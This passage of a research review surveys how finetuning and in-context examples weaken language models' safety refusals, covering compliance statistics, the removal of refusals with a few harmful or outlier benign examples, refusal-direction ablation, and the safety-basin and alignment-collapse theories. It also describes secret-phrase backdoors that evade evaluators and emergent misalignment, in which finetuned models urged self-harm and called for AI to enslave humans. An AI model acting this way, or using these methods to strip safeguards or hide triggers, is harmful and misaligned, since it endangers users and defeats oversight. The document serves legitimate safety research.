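Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, measured how earlier exchanges in a conversation affect a model's response to a new harmful request. They put up to 128 exchanges before the request, including some where the assistant had answered a harmful request and others where it had answered a harmless one.

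Three of the four models complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. Compared with no examples, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate was 10.5 percentage points lower with 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, and 17 points higher with 48 harmful and 16 harmless ones. Reordering the same 64 examples changed the rate for Google's Gemma-4-31B by 35 points. The rate for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B barely changed and stayed low throughout. This is compatible with the theorem, since other prompts might work, but it shows that developers can make a model resistant to a well-known kind of prompting.

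Dai and Patel also fitted a model in which the log-odds of complying depend on the numbers of harmful and harmless examples, N_h and N_b:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ · log(N_h + 1) + b₂ · log(N_b + 1)

For Gemma, b₂ was −0.20, so adding 31 harmless examples roughly halved the odds that it would answer the harmful request. b₂ was similar for Llama, close to zero for the Allen Institute's OLMo-3.1-32B, and slightly positive for GPT-OSS-20B.

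An earlier version of the OLMo model, which had received only supervised finetuning, reacted differently. Harmless examples made it more willing to help with harmful requests too (b₂ = +0.09). The effect disappeared after the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised training seems to have left the model's refusal of harmful requests linked to its general cooperativeness, and the later training removed that link. This evidence comes from one family of models, because few developers release intermediate versions.

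### Compliance rates in 2026

Two 2026 studies give rates for ordinary harmful requests with no examples and no deliberate attack. Dai and Patel ran four open-weight models on 1,404 requests. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested models through their companies' services, using an older set of about 520 blunt requests:

| Model | Access | What the researchers counted | Rate |
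|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weights | Answers that didn't refuse | 33.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Weights | Answers that didn't refuse | 22.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Weights | Answers that didn't refuse | 15.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weights | Answers that didn't refuse | 10.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Company's service | Unsafe answers | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Company's service | Unsafe answers | 1.9% |
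| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Company's service | Unsafe answers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Company's service | Unsafe answers | 0.2% |

The gap between the two groups is large, but better training explains less of it than the table suggests. The studies used different requests, and an answer that doesn't refuse isn't always unsafe. For example, the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a rate of 33.8 percent here but had a rate of 1.6 percent under greedy decoding in the experiment by Angell and colleagues. The older requests have also circulated since 2023, so developers have had time to train on similar ones.

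Filters may account for another part of the gap, and they also affected the RefusalBench results. Grok's service, for example, has a separate safety mechanism that returns an error for some requests. Outsiders can't tell how much the training contributes without access to the hosted models' weights.

The interface can matter as much as the choice of model. With the same weights and no added attack, DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 1.7 percent of the older requests in a chat format and 40.6 percent through an interface for filling in missing text. The effect of the model's safety training seems to depend heavily on the chat format, much as a base model's answers depend on its template.

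Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably lower the rate either. On a harder set that includes disguised requests, Li and colleagues found unsafe text in 7 percent of responses from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reasoning off and 22 percent with it on. Some of the unsafe text in the latter group appeared only in the reasoning, but 13 percent of the final answers were unsafe. For GLM-4.5-Air, another open-weight model, the rate fell from 15 percent without reasoning to 12 percent with it.

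The hosted models' low rates were also measured with a single answer per request, like the greedy column in the repeated-sampling experiment. GPT-5.2's 0.2 percent is one unsafe answer in about 520. It gave none on a second set of 200 requests, which is still consistent with an average risk of up to about 1.5 percent. Olmo-3-7B had a similarly low rate with one answer per request, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 18 percent of requests. Harmful answers may be much rarer in repeated samples from the large hosted models, but one answer per request isn't enough to tell.

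## How much finetuning changes the probability

Finetuning changes a model's weights, so it can change the odds of harmful help for every prompt at once, while rewording a request changes them only for that prompt. How much finetuning changes the odds depends mostly on the training data. Some people finetune on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Others use examples that contain nothing harmful but train the model to obey every instruction. Most use ordinary harmless data and don't intend to affect safety.

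In 2023, researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on three kinds of data. Harmful examples and obedience examples each raised the share of harmful requests it answered by almost 90 percentage points, and harmless data raised it by 19 to 26 points.

### The 2023 experiments

Most later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. They put these to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they finetuned through OpenAI's service, and to Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Each model gave one answer per request at temperature 0, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5:

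| Training data | Model | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| 10 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | +5.8 |
| 100 harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 91.8% | +6.4 |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 80.0% | +7.2 |
| 10 obedience examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 87.3% | No finite value |
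| 10 obedience examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 72.1% | No finite value |
| Harmless instructions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | +2.1 |
| Harmless instructions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | +4.2 |

Finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and removed most of its refusals. Using 100 examples instead of ten raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests by only 3 more percentage points. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to comply in general.

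Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged anything in the obedience examples. After the two shorter training runs on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the top harmfulness rating 7.3 and 49.1 percent of the time, and after the longest run, 87.3 percent. The test prompts had the same framing as the training examples. This framing alone doesn't explain the rise, because the original models gave no top-rated harmful answers with it, but the finetuned models might comply less often without it. By the 3/n rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo's original rate could have been at most about 0.9 percent, so the longest run raised its log-odds by at least 6.6, about as much as training on harmful examples did.

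The harmless data was a widely used public collection of general instructions and answers. A second harmless collection raised the rate of harmful answers from 4.5 to 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent for Llama-2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose by more percentage points, but Llama-2's odds of giving a harmful answer rose by a larger factor, about 60-fold with the first collection compared with eightfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 60-fold figure is based on a starting rate of 0.3 percent, which is a single answer out of 330. Llama-2's true starting rate could have been as high as 1.7 percent, in which case its odds rose only about elevenfold.

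The "before" rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo range from 0 to 5.5 percent because each dataset came with its own opening instructions. In both models, training on harmless data consistently weakened refusals more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for requests about other subjects.

Qi and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. The model gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2 percent of requests without the phrase and to 63.3 percent of the same requests with it. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found the model almost as safe as the original.

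### Later models and services

Larger open-weight models have proved just as easy to change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Lermen and Rogers-Smith on a Mixtral model and on versions of Llama 2-Chat with up to 70 billion parameters. The models refused every unsafe instruction before they were finetuned on harmful data, and about 1 percent afterward.

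The results from 2023 are a poorer guide to finetuning services, because the companies that run them can add safeguards. In mid-2025 Fraser and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, using the same two collections of harmless instructions as the 2023 study. On average, the finetuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original did. The service's log showed that OpenAI had checked one finished model against its usage policies before making it available. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had also changed the training or added a filter. But some of the finetuned models' answers were more abusive than any from the original.

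Finetuning data designed to cause damage has weakened models' safeguards more than ordinary harmless data has. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that GPT models remained vulnerable to finetuning on data with a small share of harmful examples, even with moderation in place. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes a method that uses only harmless examples, tested on 13 open models and three closed ones, including two versions of Google's Gemini. In early trials, low-rank adapters were too weak to change how some of the open models refused, so the researchers adjusted all the weights.

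### Ordinary harmless data

The effect of harmless data varies much more than that of harmful data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* covers seven chat models, each finetuned with adapters three times on every dataset, for 21 runs per dataset. One collection of general instructions weakened refusals in all 21 runs and another in 18, each with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 percentage points. A collection of coding instructions weakened refusals in 15 runs, with a median rise of 15 points. In the other nine runs on these three datasets, compliance rose by 2 to 10 points.

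Finetuning on datasets for a single narrow task mostly changed compliance with harmful requests by a few percentage points. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, which raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B but had little effect on the other models. Finetuning all the weights raised compliance more than training adapters did, to between 41 and 84 percent. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, had a compliance rate of 11 to 22 percent after finetuning.

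Models finetuned on harmless data can still recognise harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) found that their internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but that the models had become more inclined to comply.

The language of the data matters too. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 harmless examples in English and translated them into eight other languages. They finetuned six small models on each version, then gave every model 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in the language of its training data. These are some of the compliance rates for the three smallest models:

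| Model | Language of training | English requests, before and after | Requests in the training language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same as English |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
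| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma-3-4B, a larger model, complied with four times as many harmful requests after finetuning when both the training and the test were in Portuguese, but hardly changed when both were in English. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase. Some of it may come from the model getting better at Portuguese, since a model that writes a language badly will also fail at harmful tasks in it.

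The falls in the table may not mean that the models became safer. After finetuning, Qwen3-0.6B also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it had probably become worse in general. When Hawkins and colleagues trained for longer, compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. In a smaller check on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, compliance with English requests rose for Llama and fell for Qwen, as it had for the small models.

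### Which data does the most damage

Finetuning could weaken refusals because of what the data contains, or because any further training disturbs the weights. To separate these explanations, Fraser and colleagues took the questions from two harmless datasets and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to them. Its harmfulness rose far less than when it was finetuned on the original answers, and on one dataset it fell at first. Most of the damage therefore comes from answers that differ from what the model would have written.

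Some examples do far more damage than others. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for outliers, meaning examples that would change the model's weights unusually strongly. They picked 100 from each of two harmless datasets and finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. GPT-4 rated its answers to the 330 requests from the 2023 study on the same scale of 1 to 5:

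| Training data | Average harmfulness, first dataset | Average harmfulness, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, and training on 100 harmful examples raised its score to 3.55. Training on the outliers was therefore about as damaging as training on openly harmful data, although standard moderation tools flagged few of them. The whole dataset includes the same outliers, but its thousands of ordinary examples seem to have offset most of their effect.

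These scores are averages, not compliance rates. An average of 3.5 could mean that 62.5 percent of answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1, or that half scored 3 and half scored 4. In the 2023 study, Llama-2 averaged 3.58 when half of its answers got the top rating, so the outliers probably led to full compliance with roughly half of the requests.

In the first version of the selection, more than 90 percent of the chosen examples had extremely short answers. A model trained on them stopped refusing but replied to harmful questions in a word or two, which limits how useful it could be. After Guan and colleagues corrected for length, the finetuned models gave longer and more harmful answers. The models still lost general ability. Their score on an ordinary helpfulness test fell from 5.4 to between 3.5 and 3.9, though finetuning on 100 random examples lowered it at least as much.

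Finetuning on the outliers chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened refusals in models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, and in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The damage therefore depends partly on the data, not just on the particular model.

Other studies link further properties of the finetuning data to the loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues cite a finding by He and colleagues that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to be the most harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity between the finetuning data and the safety-tuning data as another factor. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that finetuning on harmless requests that the model was unusually inclined to refuse caused large and lasting damage.

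None of these properties reliably predicts weakened refusals by itself. Mathematical formats are on He and colleagues' list, for example, but the school mathematics problems weakened refusals in only one of the seven chat models. A developer can reasonably expect broad instruction data to weaken refusals more than data for one narrow task, but still has to test the finished model.

The intensity of the training also affects how often a model gives harmful help. The 2023 study found that larger changes to the weights at each step generally led to more harmful answers. In the multilingual study, finetuning on English data raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance rate by 35 points with the main settings and by 14 points with gentler ones.

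### How much of a small change is noise

A rise from 2 to 89 percent is too large to be measurement noise. But many of the changes from finetuning on harmless data are only a few points, about as large as several sources of noise.

Measured compliance rates depend partly on chance. Suppose a test has 440 harmful requests, as in the studies by Fraser and Hawkins, and the true compliance rate is 5 percent. If we treat the requests as a random sample, the measured rate will usually fall between 3 and 7 percent. Fraser and colleagues also ran the test five times on the same models at temperature 0.7 and found that the results generally varied more after finetuning than before. One finetuned Llama model criticised a user for a racist request in one run and wrote racist remarks in another.

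Results also depend on the random seed used in training, which determines choices such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Fraser and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on the same data with different seeds, and at one stage of training the compliance rates ranged from 73 to 82 percent. In the study of seven chat models, results from three seeds differed by a median of 5 points and in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, whether finetuning appeared to weaken refusals depended on the seed.

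These figures give a rough idea of how large a change must be before chance in training becomes an unlikely explanation. If results from different seeds follow a bell curve, a typical range of 5 points across three runs implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. A single finetuned model would then have to differ from the original by about 6 points. Two finetuned models, each trained once, would have to differ from each other by about 9 points, or by about 4 if the results were averaged over five runs of each.

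The method used to judge responses can make the compliance rate appear to change when it hasn't. Finetuned models often refuse in a different style from the original, and *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase searches therefore miss some of their refusals. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests both before and after finetuning. If a phrase search catches every refusal before finetuning but misses one in ten afterwards, the measured compliance rate will rise from 5 to 14.5 percent.

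The result also depends on whether a study counts compliance or harmful answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models finetuned on harmless instructions generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers. The two measures agreed less for smaller models, perhaps because those models wrote less coherent answers.

The finding that harmless data can weaken refusals holds despite this noise. Fraser and colleagues tested two open models on two datasets, and harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations. The noise is mainly a problem for claims, based on a single run, that one dataset, model or defence is a few points better than another.

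Noise can also hide real changes. If finetuning multiplied the odds by eight, as finetuning on harmless data did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a request with a query risk of 1 in a million would rise to about 1 in 125,000. A test with one answer per request would almost certainly find no harmful answer before or after finetuning.

Compliance rates can also miss large shifts in a model's tendency to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* compared the probability of one fixed refusal sentence for two wordings of the same 658 requests, without any finetuning in between. It was typically about 1 in 44 billion for the original wording and 1 in 4,300 for the new one, about ten million times higher. Yet a phrase search found no refusals in the answers to the new wording. Few finetuning studies have measured such probabilities directly or used the methods for rare outputs, though either would show much more about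 finetuning than compliance rates do.

### Harmful answers that nobody asked for

A compliance rate covers only harmful requests. Finetuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless requests, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after finetuning GPT-4o only on code with deliberate security flaws. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* recounts that the finetuned models encouraged users to harm themselves, made sexist remarks and declared that AI should enslave humans. Experts the researchers surveyed before publishing had not expected this. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and, among open-weight models, in Qwen-Coder-32B.

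*Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the experiments, explains why this isn't just a loss of refusals. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests and behaved quite differently from a jailbroken model that the researchers used for comparison. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on the same insecure code caused almost none if the prompts asked for it and gave a reason. What the model learned therefore depended on both the code and whether the user had wanted it to be flawed.

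The earlier formula for harmful answers across all traffic assumed that harmless requests never lead to them. Without that assumption, it becomes

rate over all traffic = m × C + (1 − m) × U

where m is the malicious share of requests, C is the rate of harmful answers to malicious requests, and U is the rate for everyone else. Suppose again that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and that finetuning has raised U from zero to 0.1 percent. A billion requests would then include about a million harmful answers that nobody asked for. Malicious users could get at most 100,000, even if the model never refused them. The larger number isn't necessarily the greater danger, because an insult or a piece of bad advice is rarely the kind of help that a malicious user wants. But a test that contains only harmful requests measures C and would miss U completely.

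Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a range of conditions besides insecure code cause the same effect, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering. U also varies with the prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar the model's internal activations on test prompts were to those on the training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more malicious the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Test questions unlike the training data can therefore make a finetuned model look safer than it is.

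Inspecting the data before training is not a reliable substitute for such tests. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data with little effect by itself can create a hidden trigger for bad behaviour when mixed with clean data of the same kind.

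## Why small weight changes can undo safety tuning

Finetuning can undo safety tuning within a few steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

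Researchers disagree about why so little training can undo safety tuning. They variously attribute it to the first words of an answer, a small mechanism inside the model, the geometry of the weights, or the model's tendency to return to what it learned in pretraining.

### Safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that safety tuning mostly changes how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer to a prompt x is the probability of its first token, h₁, times the probability of the rest:

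p(harmful answer | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest | x, h₁)

Suppose a base model opens with a compliant token 70 percent of the time, and gives harmful help in 95 percent of those cases. Its query risk is about 67 percent. If safety tuning cuts the first probability to 0.1 percent and leaves the second unchanged, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent. The model now looks safe, but finetuning can bring back the whole risk by restoring only the first probability.

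Standard training rarely changes the second factor. The example answers people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself, and a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful continuations that training would penalise.

Several measurements support this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base version of the model begin with an apology and a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. They also found that the KL divergence between the chat and base models on harmful answers was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Finetuning on harmful examples changed the chat model's predictions most at those early tokens, because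 it had given them such low probabilities.

If the early tokens matter this much, protecting them should keep the model safe. Qi and colleagues repeated the finetuning with a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens close to the original model's. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6 percent with the penalty and 88.9 percent without it. For Google's Gemma, the rates were 1.9 and 81.6 percent. The penalty hardly affected how well the models learned to summarise dialogues. This is good evidence that finetuning undoes safety tuning largely by changing how the answer opens. It doesn't show that the later tokens stayed safe, because a model that still opens with a refusal seldom gets far enough into a harmful answer for a test to check them.

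Other results show that shallow safety tuning isn't the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful beginning. When they started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for the original model. Harmful finetuning still undid its safety tuning, though often to a lesser degree. If shallowness were the only weakness, this version should have resisted finetuning much better.

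How far into an answer safety tuning reaches also depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training examples nearly tripled the average suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. A model may also continue a harmful answer even though it has detected the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but appear mainly at the special tokens that open the assistant's turn. Those signs still have to trigger a refusal, and finetuning could break that connection.

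### Refusal depends on one direction or a few weights

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. If r is this direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

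x′ = x − (r · x) r

which leaves everything in x except its component along r.

In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma answered a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

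Editing the weights can make the same removal permanent. The edit to each matrix has rank 1, while finetuning adapters often have rank 8 or 16, so even a small adapter has more than enough capacity to remove the direction. Most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within the margin of error, which fits the common observation that finetuning can remove refusals without making a model much less capable.

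But one direction doesn't account for every refusal, because the edited models could still refuse when given Meta's default safety instructions. The edited Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of 159 requests without those instructions and 22.6 percent with them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that they had different directions. Steering a model along any of these directions still had much the same effect, with fewer harmful answers but more needless refusals. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal,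 and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear what their direction represents, and that it might be danger or harm instead of refusal.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusals in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight by how much setting it to zero would affect refusals, did the same for ordinary answers, and selected the weights that mattered only for refusals. Setting these weights, less than 3 percent of the total, to zero raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90 percent. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent. Accuracy fell to about 35 percent when they removed the weights that mattered most for refusals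 without sparing those needed for ordinary answers, so the weights most important for refusals also matter for ordinary answers.

If finetuning undoes safety by changing those few weights, freezing them should prevent it. Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of the weights, starting with those most important for refusals, and finetuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions. These are the compliance rates afterwards, measured with a phrase search:

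| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against finetuning on 10 examples but made almost no difference with 100, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. This is strong evidence that finetuning doesn't have to alter the weights that produce refusals. Removing a small part of the model is enough to stop refusals, but training can also stop them by changing other weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that finetuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism.

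### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, asked how far the weights can move before a model stops refusing. They took the weights θ of four open chat models, picked a random direction d, and measured compliance with harmful requests at

θ + α · d

for different distances α. Compliance stayed low over a wide range and then jumped. Peng and colleagues call the low region the safety basin. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests behaved differently, falling gradually as the distance grew.

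On this account, finetuning is dangerous when it moves a model's weights out of the basin. Finetuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rate from 0.2 to 85.2 percent, and training on 100 harmful examples moved the weights out of the basin. When 100 safe examples were added to the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin and its compliance rate stayed near 0.2 percent. But the basin is defined as the region where the model refuses, so showing that a model is still in the basin doesn't explain why it refuses.

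The number of directions in weight space mostly explains how harmful finetuning can work so quickly even though the basin is wide. In a space with n dimensions, a random step moves only about 1/√n of its length along any one chosen direction, or about 1/84,000 for 7 billion weights. If refusals depend on a few directions, a large random change will hardly affect them, while a much smaller change from finetuning can move straight along them. Peng and colleagues note that random directions are nearly at right angles to the path of finetuning, so the basin's width in random directions is a poor guide to how far finetuning can safely go.

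The edge may look steep partly because of how Peng and colleagues measured refusal. They used settings that give the same answer every time and searched the answers for refusal phrases. A request therefore counts as refused until the most likely opening is no longer a refusal, and then it counts as answered. This could make a steady change in log-odds look like a sudden collapse, especially if many requests switch at about the same distance. Measuring the probability of refusal at each distance would show how steep the edge really is.

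Peng and colleagues also propose a score for the average depth of the basin. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 73. After finetuning on the same data, Llama-2 complied with harmful requests slightly less often than Vicuna, but with 100 harmful examples the rates were 95.4 and 96.7 percent. Such a small difference between only two models is weak evidence that the score predicts anything useful. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a minimum level of safety after finetuning from the size of the basin and the distance the weights have moved. This guarantee is useful only when the weights move a short distance, because it has to hold for the worst direction they could move in.

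### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a language model to a set of springs. They argue that a tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it, because the pretraining dataset is far larger than the safety dataset. They call this tendency elasticity.

The argument treats a model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a dataset well can store it in fewer bits, so the compression rate measures how well the model fits the data. Suppose a model fits a large dataset D₁ and a small one D₂, and then has to make room for a little new data. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

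change in fit to D₂ ≈ k × change in fit to D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the safety dataset, the model's fit to the safety data will change about 1,000 times as fast. This is like two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull.

The theory predicts that finetuning will weaken safety behaviour quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approaches its pretrained state. Ji and colleagues report this pattern in experiments on several models, with a stronger effect in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

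However, the theorem assumes that one model trains on all three datasets together. In real finetuning, the model usually trains only on the new data, so the loss includes no pretraining data to pull it back. Unlike a stretched spring, a tuned model doesn't return to its earlier state unless something changes its weights. Elasticity may describe where finetuned models tend to go, but the theorem doesn't explain why they go there.

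The theory also makes a prediction about where the model ends up. Qi and colleagues tested base, tuned and finetuned models on the same 330 requests, which allows a rough check:

| Model | Base | Safety-tuned | Tuned, then finetuned on dialogue summaries | Tuned, then finetuned on 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 1.5% | 23.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 81.6% |

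After harmful finetuning, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 20 percentage points more often than its base model, and Gemma gave them slightly less often than its own. Finetuning on harmless summaries moved Llama-2 about 60 percent of the way back to its base model's rate in log-odds and hardly moved Gemma. A base model's rate depends on its prompt template, so small differences mean little, but a gap as large as Llama-2's is hard to explain as a return to pretraining behavior. The harmful examples taught it to comply, and nothing in the training kept its rate from rising above the base model's.

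The finetuned models also keep much of what they learned in assistant training, such as answering in the expected format, so their harmful answers can be more useful than a base model's even when both refuse equally often.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the direction of movement more directly. They finetuned two models on different fifths of a harmless dataset and computed the KL divergence from each finetuned model to its pretrained and safety-tuned versions. The examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, moved both models towards their pretrained versions. Qwen-2.5-7B ended up closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to its safety-tuned one (0.25). Llama-3.1-8B stayed much closer to its safety-tuned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

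Those examples also pushed some final-layer weights back towards their pretrained values more strongly than ordinary examples did. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.41, and there was no such effect in the middle layers. This is evidence of a partial drift towards pretraining that depends on the model and the data, not of a general return to base-model behaviour.

### The alignment instability condition

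It is puzzling that finetuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. If refusals in a model with n weights depend on d directions, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length in those directions. With 100 such directions and 3 billion weights, that is 1 part in 30 million. Training on mathematics has no obvious connection to refusals, so one might expect it to leave them unchanged.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still turn towards them. Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

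1. A few directions in weight space account for almost all of the sensitivity of the model's safety behaviour.
2. The first finetuning update is nearly at right angles to those directions.
3. The finetuning loss curves in a way that bends later updates towards them. The strength of this effect is γ.

A model with two weights shows how the bending works. Suppose x affects the new task, y affects refusals, and finetuning minimises

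L = −x − c · x · y

with both weights starting at zero. At first, changing y makes no difference to the loss, so training only increases x. Once x is above zero, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training starts to change y as well. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. Nothing in the task concerned refusals, but changing the refusal weight became useful after the other weight had moved.

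For a real model, let g be the gradient of the finetuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its curvature. The weights then move by

−t · g + (t²/2) · H · g + smaller terms

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second can have a large one. Springer and colleagues measure the harm with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much small weight changes affect the model's answers. For small changes, the harm grows with the square of the movement in the sensitive directions, and that movement grows with t², so the harm grows with t⁴. Ignoring the smaller terms, the harm is at least γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by 16. This could explain why a model seems stable for several steps and then fails quickly.

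It also means that a defence would have to keep correcting the updates throughout training, rather than only removing the dangerous part of the first one.

### Whether degradation is inevitable

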